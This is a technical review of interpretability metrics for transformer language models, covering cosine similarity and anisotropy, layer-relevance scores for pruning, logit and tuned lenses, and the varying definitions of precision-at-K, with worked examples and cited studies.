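In layer 11 of XLNet, random pairs had an average cosine of 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed over 99% of that value. In the final layer, the dominant coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the dominant coordinate were constant, r would be roughly 8 and the average cosine about 0.99.

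A large coordinate that varies a lot can determine by itself which pairs look most alike, whereas a large but constant one raises every cosine by a similar amount and leaves the ranking to the other coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel distinguished the two cases by deleting the dominant coordinates and checking how well the new cosines predicted the old ones across pairs. In layer 11 of BERT, after they deleted one coordinate, the remaining 767 explained only 5% of the variation in the original cosines. In GPT-2's final layer, after they deleted three, the rest explained 23%. In Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, the rest still explained 99.8% after they deleted one.

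They also tested whether the model's predictions depended on the same coordinates. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated the cosines barely changed the predictions, so a high cosine in these models could mostly reflect coordinates that had almost no effect on the output. The mismatch between the coordinates' influence on the cosine and their influence on the predictions was smaller in BERT.

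The dominant coordinates often tracked position or punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two inputs had an average cosine above 0.99, whatever the tokens were. Tokens at other positions averaged 0.62. A cosine of 0.65 between two GPT-2 states is therefore unremarkable, and so is 0.99 if both are first tokens. The comparison group has to match the states in layer and position.

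One explanation for anisotropy is that training repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare tokens in the same direction. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested whether rare tokens fully explain anisotropy by measuring it in models without a conventional vocabulary. Models that read characters or bytes were also anisotropic, and those that predicted characters or bytes as well seemed even more so. Every layer of every speech model had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Results varied among vision transformers, one of which was close to isotropic, and most convolutional vision models had low averages.

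Part of the effect appears before training. Godey and colleagues took a transformer block with random weights, added a common vector to all its inputs and varied that vector's length. At every length, the outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs. In saved checkpoints of a BERT model, they also found that queries and keys drifted along shared directions while attention became more concentrated on particular tokens. They suggest that training favours concentrated attention, with anisotropy as a by-product.

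A common drift doesn't explain every case. If it did, layers with a longer average state would have higher average cosines. Godey and colleagues found this relationship in most of the language models, but not in GPT-2, where they doubt that their statistic is suitable, or in the speech models HuBERT and Whisper-base. Subtracting the average state may not be enough for such models.

### Remedies and their costs

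Several corrections transform the states before the cosine is computed. In the table, μ is the average state over some sample, σ is the vector of standard deviations for each coordinate, Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, and C is the covariance matrix of the rows of W_U.

| Remedy | Vector used in the cosine | What it assumes | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | h − μ | The average state is irrelevant to the question | Anything that all the sampled prompts share |
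| Standardising | (h − μ)/σ, for each coordinate | All coordinates matter equally | Real differences in importance between coordinates |
| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ) | All directions matter equally | Structure in the variances and correlations |
| Causal inner product | C^(−1/2) u, for a concept direction u | Concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular | The value of perpendicularity as evidence |

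**Centring** removes the shared part c if the sample average is a good estimate of it. But if every prompt is in French, the average also includes whatever the model represents about French, and centring removes that too. Centring a small sample also distorts the cosines. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if they have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(n − 1). This is −0.11 for ten states and −1 for two, however similar the two were before centring.

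In current models, centring can matter less than the size of the shared part suggests. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, on which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. They took the word with the higher cosine as the model's choice and compared it with the majority choice of human raters. Centring improved agreement in most cases, but only slightly. This may be because, in the formula above, a shared part raises every cosine without changing their order if r is the same for all the words. Anisotropy can therefore leave the ranking of pairs intact even though it undermines a claim that 0.9 is high.

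**Standardising** also deals with coordinates that vary too much. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates had very high variance. Standardising worked best, improving the match consistently except in BERT's early layers. However, it depends on the coordinate axes, so rotating the whole residual stream would change the result. It also gives a coordinate containing only faint noise as much weight as any other.

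The same comparison tested two alternatives that avoid some of these drawbacks. The first replaces each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector. It needs no sample of other states and improved on the raw cosine in every layer, though often by less than standardising did. The second, all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean and then removes the directions in which the states vary most (seven in this test). It was generally effective but failed in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2, and its results depended heavily on the number of directions removed. It may also remove the direction that a study is about, if the states vary most along that direction.

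**Whitening** rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions and no two coordinates correlate. This discards structure, but it leaves the cosine unchanged by shifts and invertible linear changes of coordinates, because the covariance matrix Σ changes along with the states and cancels the linear change. Whitening also needs a lot of data. At d = 4,096, Σ has about 8.4 million separate entries. If a researcher whitens 1,000 linearly independent states using only their own covariance, every pair has a cosine of exactly −1/999, regardless of the states. Yao and colleagues cite a more general result: when there are no more inputs than dimensions, a similarity measure that is unchanged by all invertible linear changes can't distinguish between sets of linearly independent states.

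**The causal inner product** is meant to make the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. A word's language and the gender it refers to are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) looked for such an inner product in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, where they asked how to interpret cosine similarity when the ordinary dot product has no special status. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives it as uᵀC⁻¹v, where C is the covariance of the token vectors. This is equivalent to whitening the vectors with C and then taking their dot product.

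Researchers still use it. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for example, uses it to study how a model's directions for different languages relate to one another. But it is defined in the space of W_U, so applying it to a state from layer 40 requires the logit lens's assumption that such states are already in the final layer's coordinates.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 critique, reports that the perpendicular directions that Park and colleagues found appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Chance explains much of this, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Whitening also makes directions closer to perpendicular. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately, unless concepts that aren't separable have clearly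 higher cosines under the same inner product.

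## Cosine similarity as a measure of what a layer does

If a layer's output points almost the same way as its input, the layer seems to do little. Researchers turn this idea into a layer-relevance score, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the state entering a layer and the state leaving it:

relevance of layer l = average of [1 − cos(h_{l−1}, h_l)]

The average is over all tokens in a sample of text. A layer that never changes the direction of a state scores 0.

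The score is popular because it takes little compute and needs no labels. One run of the model over the text scores every layer, whereas testing each layer by removing it takes one run per layer. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) reports timings for both approaches on Llama 3 8B. Choosing a quarter of the model to remove took about 9 minutes with the cosine score and 4.6 hours with removal tests. For the 70B version, the paper estimates that removing half the model using removal tests would take between 1 and 8.5 days on two high-end GPUs.

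The score is mostly used for pruning, which deletes parts of a model to make it smaller and faster. *GatePrune* (2025) reports that ShortGPT, a well-known pruning method, removed 4 of the 40 layers of Llama 13B with comparable accuracy. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the same score to image models, either to whole layers or to their attention and MLP parts separately. *Prune&Comp* (2025) reverses the sign convention used here, describing a high score as indicating high cosine similarity and therefore a redundant layer.

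### Why the score is usually tiny

Let u be the update that a layer adds, ρ its length as a fraction of the incoming state's length, and c its cosine similarity with that state. Then

cos(h_{l−1}, h_l) = (1 + ρc) / √(1 + 2ρc + ρ²)

If a layer's update is perpendicular to the state (c = 0) and one fifth as long (ρ = 0.2), the cosine similarity between the states before and after the layer is 1/√1.04 ≈ 0.981, so the layer scores only 0.019. For short updates, the score is roughly ρ²(1 − c²)/2, so halving the update's length cuts the score to about a quarter, or 0.005 in this case.

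Small changes in direction can add up to a large one over many layers. If 20 consecutive layers each add an update one fifth as long as the current state and perpendicular to everything before it, the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output is about 0.98, but the similarity between the first state and the last is only 0.68.

The residual connection alone produces cosines near 1 whenever updates are short compared with the stream, even without anisotropy, as in the example above. Csordás and colleagues found that states at neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B had cosines often close to 1, but they attribute this to anisotropy.

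Late layers are especially likely to have updates that are short relative to the stream. Csordás and colleagues explain that, at the start of training, the normalisation before each part of a layer keeps all updates at about the same expected length, while the stream gets longer as updates accumulate. A model could compensate by learning larger weights in later layers, but most training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights.

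The score can therefore understate what late layers contribute to the output. A perpendicular update of length 20 scores 0.106 if the incoming state has length 40, but only 0.019 if the incoming state has length 100. Yet the logits depend on the final sum, in which both updates have length 20, so the updates have equal direct effects on the logits if they point the same way and no later layer cancels them.

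### Strengthening, erasing and writing

The score also doesn't show whether an update adds to what the state already contains or removes some of it. When ρ = 0.2, an update that adds (c = 0.5) scores 0.012 and one that removes (c = −0.5) scores 0.018. Csordás and colleagues measured c and ρ separately, which is more informative. Their ten maths problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school questions, and they repeated many of the tests on other Llama 3.1 models and on Qwen 3.

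They interpret a positive c as a layer strengthening features already in the stream, a negative c as the layer erasing them, and a c near zero as the layer writing new ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, c was near zero at the first layer, mostly positive over the next stretch of layers, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turned positive again around the middle. At about the same depth, the relative length of the updates fell sharply, especially for attention, and it rose again only in the last few layers.

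Csordás and colleagues state two limits of this reading. First, models probably store features in superposition, packing more features into the stream than it has dimensions. The features can't then all be perpendicular, so writing a new one may produce a cosine well away from zero. Second, if a layer writes new features while also erasing or strengthening old ones, the cosine doesn't show the new ones. For example, if the state is (10, 0) and the update is (−2, 5), the cosine is −0.37, which suggests erasure, although most of the update is new.

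A cosine of zero is ambiguous even without superposition. Suppose a state holds two features at equal strength, (5, 5, 0), and a layer adds (−2, 2, 0), weakening the first and strengthening the second. The cosine between the state and the update is 0, as it would be if the layer had written a new feature.

Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer to find out what depends on it. They ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with the layer's input passed straight to the next layer, and measured how much each later layer's update changed relative to its original length. They kept the largest change over all positions and prompts, in case some layers matter only rarely. In another version, they skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effects on later tokens.

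Taking the maximum makes the weak effects in the second half more convincing, since a single token with a strong effect would have raised the figure. The strong effects in the first half become less convincing, because they may be typical or may come from a few unusual tokens. Unlike the other models, Qwen 3 32B had early layers that seemed to work independently until about layer 40, where the model began to combine information from different positions.

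Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half of a model mostly refines the probability distribution for the current token instead of computing intermediate results for later use. They also found no sign that harder problems use more depth. They tested 20 examples for each difficulty level of a maths dataset and for each number of steps in a multi-hop dataset, and the layers that mattered were at about the same depth in every group.

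### Do late layers only refine the prediction?

The skipping results don't depend on a lens, but the claim about refinement relies partly on the logit lens, whose predictions agree with the final prediction only in the second half of the model. The same pattern would appear if early layers stored good predictions in coordinates that the lens can't decode.

A tuned lens corrects for such differences, so comparing the two lenses on one model tests this alternative. *Darkness Visible* (2026) did so on a 12-layer model with 204,800 tokens, measuring how often each lens's top token was correct. After six layers, accuracy was 8.6% with the logit lens and 16.2% with the tuned lens. Both reached 39.0% at the end. Of the total improvement from the embedding onward, 79% came in the second half with the logit lens and 64% with the tuned lens. The logit lens therefore exaggerated the late improvement,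 but most of it remained with the tuned lens. The tuned lens may understate the late improvement, since it can learn to predict what later layers compute.

Protein models show a similar pattern. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) used mostly tuned lenses to test 26 models that predict amino acids instead of words. The KL divergence from the final distribution fell most clearly in the later layers, while the top prediction often agreed with the final one much earlier. That agreement is easier to reach than in a language model because there are only about 20 amino acids. ESM3 was the exception: skipping early layers had the weakest effects, and accuracy at predicting the effects of mutations was largely flat over the first 60% of layers.

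It is less clear that the change in cosine and the change in the logit lens results mark the same transition. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) repeated the measurements on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and defined each transition numerically. The cosine transition was the layer where c turned positive, and the logit lens transition was the layer where the KL divergence fell below half its maximum or where top-5 overlap first exceeded 0.3.

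On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, these points came at layers 43, 60 and 61 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B. Across models and tasks, the cosine usually changed sign between 56% and 75% of the way through, and the lens measures usually crossed their thresholds between 75% and 97%. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a KL divergence begins to fall well before it halves. Even so, the measures agree less closely than the Llama results suggest. Hu and colleagues call their measures somewhat unstable, and one KL result put the transition only 7% of the way through a model.

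"Refining" may also be too weak a word for what late layers do. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung et al., 2025) applied tuned lenses to four models, including Llama 3 8B. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the model, and their order kept changing in the second half. That order determines the model's answer, even if changing it alters only a small part of the distribution.

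Gupta and colleagues checked this account without a lens. While Pythia 6.9B was answering a multiple-choice exam question, they replaced the state at the answer position with the same layer's state from a sentiment question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the exam's letters, but past a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens showed the change at about the same depth. This confirms that the state comes to determine which options are available, but not that later layers select among them.

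Their results for the earliest layers are harder to interpret. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at layer 1 were among the ten most common in the language, and about 80% of these predictions had changed by the final layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses. But the tuned lens's constant vector could also produce this pattern by favouring common tokens. They report that further tests of the lens support their reading.

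Late layers can also move away from a good answer. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short family stories, such as one in which Michael has a son John and John has a sister Elizabeth, and asked how the first and last person were related. The logit lens gave high probability to family words from about two-thirds of the way through every model, but in almost all of them that probability dipped in the final layers. On stories with ten steps, the lens reached up to 50% accuracy in the middle of Phi-4-Reasoning, but the model's final output was right only 10% of the time and was often a blank line. Curth and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they didn't use the model's expected prompt format.

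The same experiments give limited support to the idea that models use more layers for harder problems. In some of the larger models, answers to easier stories emerged several layers earlier than answers to harder ones. Curth and colleagues restricted answers to one token, whereas Csordás and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in longer answers, which could hide such differences.

### Does the score predict what happens when a layer is removed?

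A low relevance score suggests that the model could do without the layer. Hinostroza and colleagues tested this in theory and in practice.

They prove that removing a transformer's lowest-scoring layer can reduce its accuracy on a dataset from 100% to zero, however small that layer's score is. A simple version of their construction has three coordinates. The final layer uses the first as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "London", and ignores the third.

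| | Paris | London | Ignored | Layer's relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.005 |
| After layer 3 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |

Layer 3 adds ten times the "Paris" coordinate to itself and sets the ignored coordinate to zero. With all three layers, the model answers "Paris". Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to multiply, so the final state is (0, 1, 0) and the model answers "London". If both tens become hundreds, layer 2's score falls to 0.00005, but the model still needs layer 2 to answer "Paris".

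The construction requires a later layer that amplifies the small change, and dimensions irrelevant to the answer where other layers can make large changes and so score highly. In the example, the irrelevant coordinate also makes the state long, which shrinks layer 2's score. Hinostroza and colleagues set the weights by hand, so the theorem proves only that a low score doesn't guarantee that a layer is dispensable. They expect both conditions to arise in trained models, since much of what a model computes is irrelevant to any one task.

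For the practical test, they removed layers one at a time from three open language models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which were obviously important, leaving 28 in each model. The correlation between relevance score and change in accuracy was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. The sign is negative because removing higher-scoring layers tended to cause larger drops. Squaring the correlations shows that the score accounted for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation. *SimDiff* (2026) also calls cosine similarity alone a deficient criterion whose performance depends on the model's architecture, and combines it with measures of how much adjacent states differ.

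The relevance score fails most clearly for layer 16 of OLMo. The layer scored low, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell to the level of random guessing.

Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the layers by relevance score and by the actual drop in accuracy, and found that the score gave the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This result is less damning than it sounds. A random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time (27 out of 28), and the score got about 52 of the 840 ranks exactly right, compared with 30 expected by chance. Exact rank is also too strict a test, because a ranking that swapped every neighbouring pair of layers would get all 28 ranks wrong and still have a rank correlation of 0.99 with the truth.

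The figure for substantial errors alone was 53.6%. This is more informative, but its meaning depends on how large an error must be to count as substantial. A random ranking would be off by more than three places 77% of the time and by more than seven places 54% of the time. The correlations are better evidence against the score than either percentage because a correlation of zero has a clear meaning.

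The correlations themselves may be somewhat too low, because leaving out the outermost layers removed the cases that were easiest to identify. The relevance score was also averaged over every token in long stretches of text, while accuracy on the general text datasets depended only on the last token of each example. For the multiple-choice datasets, the prompts differed too. A layer that matters mainly at the answer position could therefore have a low average score, so part of the mismatch may come from the averaging rather than the cosine itself.

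Cosine similarity and accuracy can lead to different conclusions about which layers matter. Earlier researchers found that cosine scores were much the same on every dataset and concluded that some layers are unimportant whatever the task. Hinostroza and colleagues measured accuracy instead and found large differences between tasks. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a maths dataset and about 1% on a programming dataset. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the maths dataset and lowered it by about 6% on the programming dataset.

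They also revisited a claim by Gromov and colleagues that reasoning depends more on the deeper layers than recalling facts does. When they pruned Llama 3 8B by cosine score, performance on HellaSwag fell early, in line with the claim. When they chose layers by their effect on accuracy, the model still scored over 75% with 22% of its layers removed. Some of the difference came from the pruning procedure, since removing layers one at a time and recalculating the cosine scores after each removal also made the drop less abrupt.

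### Accuracy after removal is not a neutral yardstick

Hinostroza and colleagues propose replacing the cosine score with the share of above-chance accuracy that a model loses without the layer:

relevance = 1 − max(accuracy without the layer − chance, 0) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

For example, if a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 58% without a layer, the layer's relevance is 1 − 33/55 = 0.4. A negative value means the model does better without the layer. The measure makes sense only when the full model beats chance.

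This directly tests whether a model needs a layer for a particular task, but the result depends on the data. Hinostroza and colleagues used each measure to choose a quarter of Llama 3 8B to remove, then tested what remained on eight benchmarks. The full model averaged 70.0%.

| Data used to choose the layers | Average accuracy, cosine score | Average accuracy, accuracy-based score |
|---|---|---|
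| General web text | 59.7% | 50.2% |
| A mix of training data from all eight benchmarks | 60.1% | 65.0% |
| Each benchmark's own training data | 59.5% | 67.5% |

With web text, where no task was specified, the cosine score did better than every alternative tested. With data from the benchmarks themselves, the accuracy-based score was clearly better, as expected, since it selected layers for the same kind of performance that the final test measured. When Hinostroza and colleagues used data from only one benchmark, the accuracy-based score's average across all eight ranged from 56.3% to 63.2%, depending on the benchmark, while the cosine score's average stayed near 60%. That stability is useful when the eventual task is unknown, but it also means the cosine score can't identify which layers a particular task needs.

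Scores that compare the model's outputs before and after removing a layer did no better than cosine similarity in any of the three settings, although they take about as long to compute as the accuracy-based score. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites other pruning comparisons in which cosine similarity did better than KL divergence, Euclidean distance and other measures. The weak correlations for single layers therefore don't rule out using cosine similarity for pruning, where it only has to find a reasonable set of layers to delete.

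Removing a layer is also an imperfect test of what it computes, because the later layers then receive states unlike those in training. A large drop in accuracy may come from this disruption as well as from the loss of the layer's own work. Hinostroza and colleagues found signs of such interactions between layers in Mistral. On the maths dataset, layer 17 became far more important after they removed some later layers, while layer 31 became less important after they removed layer 23. They suggest that layer 31 had been correcting for harm done by layer 23. Accuracy was 0.22 after they removed the eight layers that initially scored as least relevant, but 0.44 when they removed eight layers one at a time and recalculated the scores after each removal.

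Fine-tuning a pruned model can repair much of the damage. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and fine-tuned the rest on each task. The models then performed almost equally well whether the removed layers had been chosen by accuracy or by cosine similarity. Even when the layers were chosen at random, fine-tuning raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, from 46% to 82%, compared with 89% for both other methods. On MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, the random version recovered only to 35%, while the others reached about 60%. The recovery doesn't show how much of the original drop came from unfamiliar inputs, because fine-tuning can also teach the remaining layers to do the work of the removed ones.

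Replacing a layer's update with its average over many inputs is a less disruptive test than deleting it. In the three-coordinate example, layer 2 adds the same vector whatever the prompt, so its average update equals its real one and the model would still answer "Paris". Deleting layer 2 shows that the model depends on that vector, but the layer computes nothing about the prompt. In the general version of the proof, the layer adds a different vector for each correct answer, and averaging would lose that information.

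## Precision-at-K: different measurements under one name

Precision-at-K comes from information retrieval, the field that studies search engines. A search engine returns a ranked list of documents, and human judges decide which documents are relevant to the query. Precision-at-K is the share of the first K results that are relevant:

precision-at-K = (number of relevant items in the top K) / K

If four of the first ten results are relevant, precision-at-10 is 0.4. The measure suits web search, where people rarely look past the first page, and it doesn't require knowing how many relevant documents exist. However, Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, part of a 2008 textbook, describes it as the least stable of the common measures. It also averages badly across queries, because the highest possible score depends on how many documents are relevant. If only eight are relevant,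 even a perfect search engine scores 8/20 = 0.4 at K = 20.

The maximum precision-at-K is usually even lower for next-token predictions. If "Paris" is the only relevant token, a list of ten tokens that includes it scores 0.1, and no list of K tokens can score more than 1/K. A paper that reports a precision of 0.8 at K = 10 with only one relevant token must be using another formula, as most interpretability papers do.

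Some papers still use the original meaning. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, when added to its hidden state. To see what such a vector stands for, Nadaf applied the logit lens to it and reported the share of the top 50 tokens that were correct outputs for the task. Many tokens can be correct, so the score can exceed 1/50, but the maximum varies by task. For the task of giving a word's first letter, the maximum is 26/50 = 0.52 if each of the 26 letters counts once.

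### Four formulas

Let p be the model's final distribution and q_l the lens's distribution at layer l. T_K(p) and T_K(q_l) are the sets of the K highest-ranked tokens in each distribution.

| Score | Value | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Top-pick precision | 1 if the top token of q_l is in T_K(p), otherwise 0 | Does the model's final top K include the lens's favourite? |
| Top-K accuracy | 1 if the top token of p (or the correct token) is in T_K(q_l), otherwise 0 | Does the lens's top K include the answer? |
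| Top-K overlap | Number of tokens in both T_K(p) and T_K(q_l), divided by K | How many tokens do the two lists share? |
| Pass@k | Share of known intermediate concepts that are in T_k(q_l) for at least one layer l | Does the lens show the unspoken step anywhere? |

Researchers average the first three scores over many token positions. At K = 1 these three are identical if top-K accuracy uses the model's own final token, since each then measures whether the two top tokens match. For larger K they can differ greatly.

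**Top-pick precision**, which Yom Din and colleagues call Precision@k, is precision at 1 with K relevant items in retrieval terms. The lens contributes only its single top token, whatever the value of K. Raising K increases the number of tokens that count as a match.

**Top-K accuracy** reverses the roles by checking whether a single answer token is among the lens's top K tokens. This is recall, the share of relevant items that a search finds, with one relevant item. Nadaf used it at K = 1, 5 and 10, with the correct answer as the target rather than the model's own prediction. The choice of target matters whenever the model is wrong. If the model wrongly answers "London", a lens that shows "London" scores 1 when the target is the model's final token and 0 when the target is the correct answer. The score also needs an answer that one token can identify. Nadaf used a different test for a task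 that asked the model to reverse the sentiment of a sentence, because a positive or negative answer could begin with almost any token.

**Top-K overlap** treats both lists equally. It matches what retrieval researchers call R-precision, in which the list is as long as the number of relevant items, so a perfect score is always 1. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) compared the top 50 tokens for GPT-2 medium's attention heads with those for later states and the final output, using 100 factual prompts that the model answered correctly. After they multiplied the heads' outputs by the matrix the model uses to add them to the residual stream, the overlap rose with depth, except for a drop in the last layers. The raw outputs showed no such agreement. An overlap near zero can therefore mean that a vector is in the wrong coordinates for the lens.

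Katz and Belinkov credit their formula to Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, who in fact defined two slightly different scores. One measures how much of a hidden state's top-K list appears in any of several other lists, which come from the layer's most active parameter vectors:

R_K = (tokens of T_K(h) that appear in at least one of the m lists) / K

With a single list (m = 1), R_K equals top-K overlap. Adding lists can raise R_K but never lower it. Dar and colleagues used K = 100, so ten lists could cover up to 1,000 different tokens. They therefore compared each score with the score for a randomly chosen hidden state, which is the right kind of baseline because the extra lists can raise its score too.

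Their other score is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens the two lists share by the number of distinct tokens across both. If the top-K overlap is o, the Jaccard index is o/(2 − o), so an overlap of 0.5 becomes 0.33. The two scores always rank pairs of lists in the same order, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge how much the lists agree.

Unlike the other three measurements, **pass@k** does not use the model's final output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts. They knew each prompt's intermediate concept in advance, and it was always a single-token word. They chose one token position per prompt and counted the concept as recovered if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. In coding benchmarks, pass@k instead means the chance that at least one of k attempted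 programs works.

### One pair of rankings, four results

Suppose we apply a lens to a state at the end of the prompt "The capital of the country where the Louvre stands is" and get the following rankings.

| Rank | Final output | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | the |
| 2 | Lyon | a |
| 3 | the | France |
| 4 | France | Paris |
| 5 | a | Lyon |

At K = 3, top-pick precision is 1 because the lens's top token, "the", is third in the final ranking. Top-K accuracy is 0 because "Paris" is fourth in the lens's ranking. The two top-three lists share one token, "the", so top-K overlap is 1/3. Pass@3 for this single concept and layer is 1 because "France" is third in the lens's ranking.

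A paper could accurately report any of these numbers as the lens's score at K = 3. The top-pick precision of 1 is the most misleading for a reader interested in the Louvre, since it comes entirely from "the", a word that could plausibly follow almost any sentence ending in "is". The pass@3 of 1 gives some information about the unspoken step but doesn't measure whether the lens agrees with the output.

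The scores also react differently to a change in K:

| K | Top-pick precision | Top-K accuracy | Top-K overlap | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Top-pick precision, top-K accuracy and pass@k can never fall as K increases, because a larger K makes them more lenient, but top-K overlap can. If one list begins "Paris", "Lyon" and the other begins "Paris", "the", the overlap falls from 1 at K = 1 to 1/2 at K = 2.

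### Overlaps that don't involve tokens

The overlap formula works on any two lists of equal length, and some papers apply it to lists that are not drawn from a vocabulary. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained an agent to follow instructions such as "go to the green ball" in a simulated grid world. They then compared its internal vectors for 108 instructions with other models' vectors for the same sentences. For each instruction, they found the K nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in each model and calculated the share that the two lists had in common, which they call P@k. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) uses the same formula to compare layers and calls it neighbourhood overlap.

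Neighbour overlap measures whether two models, or two layers, group the same inputs together, not what either would predict. The overlap expected by chance also differs. With 108 sentences, two unrelated models will share about 14% of their 15 nearest neighbours, whereas two random lists of 15 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 will almost never share one.

*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) applies the formula to the coordinates of a hidden state. Its "top-k overlap" is the share of the 1,024 largest coordinates, by absolute value, that two states have in common. Each state has 5,376 coordinates, so two random selections would have an average overlap of 0.19. The overlap stayed above 0.99 at stable positions and fell as low as 0.30 elsewhere, not far above chance. Because the score ignores sign, a vector and its opposite have an overlap of 1, although their cosine similarity is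 −1.

### What Yom Din and colleagues measured

The best-known use of top-pick precision is in *Jump to Conclusions*, the 2023 paper that introduced the least-squares map. Its main language model was the 48-layer GPT-2, which has 1,600 dimensions. Yom Din and colleagues fitted the maps on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, tested them on another 3,000, and compared each one with the identity map, which amounts to the logit lens.

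Their finding that the fitted maps reproduce later states better than the identity does rests on the r² score. For one coordinate, r² is

r² = 1 − Σ(true value − predicted value)² / Σ(true value − mean)²

An r² of 1 means the prediction is perfect, 0 means it is no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative value means it is worse than that. They averaged r² over all coordinates with equal weight, so a few very large coordinates can't dominate the result as they can in cosine similarity.

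A better r² needn't give better token predictions, so they also measured top-pick precision. In GPT-2's early layers, the fitted map scored:

| K | Top-pick precision in early layers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28–45% |
| 5 | 52–74% |
| 10 | 62–82% |

At K = 1 the fitted map beat the identity by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to layer 44. Yom Din and colleagues conclude that early states often approximate the final prediction accurately.

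The figures for K = 1 are the easiest to interpret, and they give this conclusion only modest support. At these layers, the lens's top token differed from the model's in more than half of all cases. The figures for K = 10 are much higher, but they measure how often the lens's top token was among the model's top ten, not how often the model's top token was among the lens's top ten. A common word such as "the" can meet this criterion even if the lens uses little information from the state.

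The map may also get some predictions right simply by learning which words tend to follow which. A matrix can learn this in GPT-2 because the state at each position starts out as the embedding of the current word, so some predictions could be correct even before the model has processed the rest of the sentence. BERT offers a partial check, because Yom Din and colleagues measured its state at the gap it has to fill, which starts from the same placeholder in every sentence. There, the map's precision in the first ten layers was between 8% and 52%, depending on the layer and K, and it exceeded 25% at K = 1 from layer 3 onwards. The identity scored close to zero in those layers for every K. Since the placeholder contains no information about the missing word, the map's success must come from context that attention has brought in, or from favouring words that are common everywhere.

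Yom Din and colleagues then checked BERT's predictions by hand on 50 sentences from news articles. For the states at all 25 depths (the embedding and the 24 layers), they counted how many of the top five tokens would be grammatical in the gap. The rate was 85.4% for the fitted map and 52.8% for the identity. The identity had the higher count in fewer than 4.3% of the 1,250 cases.

This plausibility check measures something different from agreement. In one example, BERT's final top five predictions for the gap after "aldridge had shoulder surgery in" were all months, starting with "september". At layer 12, the fitted map gave five years, starting with "2009", while the identity gave "cyclist" and "emergencies" among others. The years are plausible, but top-pick precision and top-K overlap are both 0 for any K up to 5. These scores can't distinguish a lens that produces the right kind of word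 from one that produces nonsense. Plausibility has the opposite weakness, because a token can fit a sentence grammatically but be unrelated to what the model is computing.

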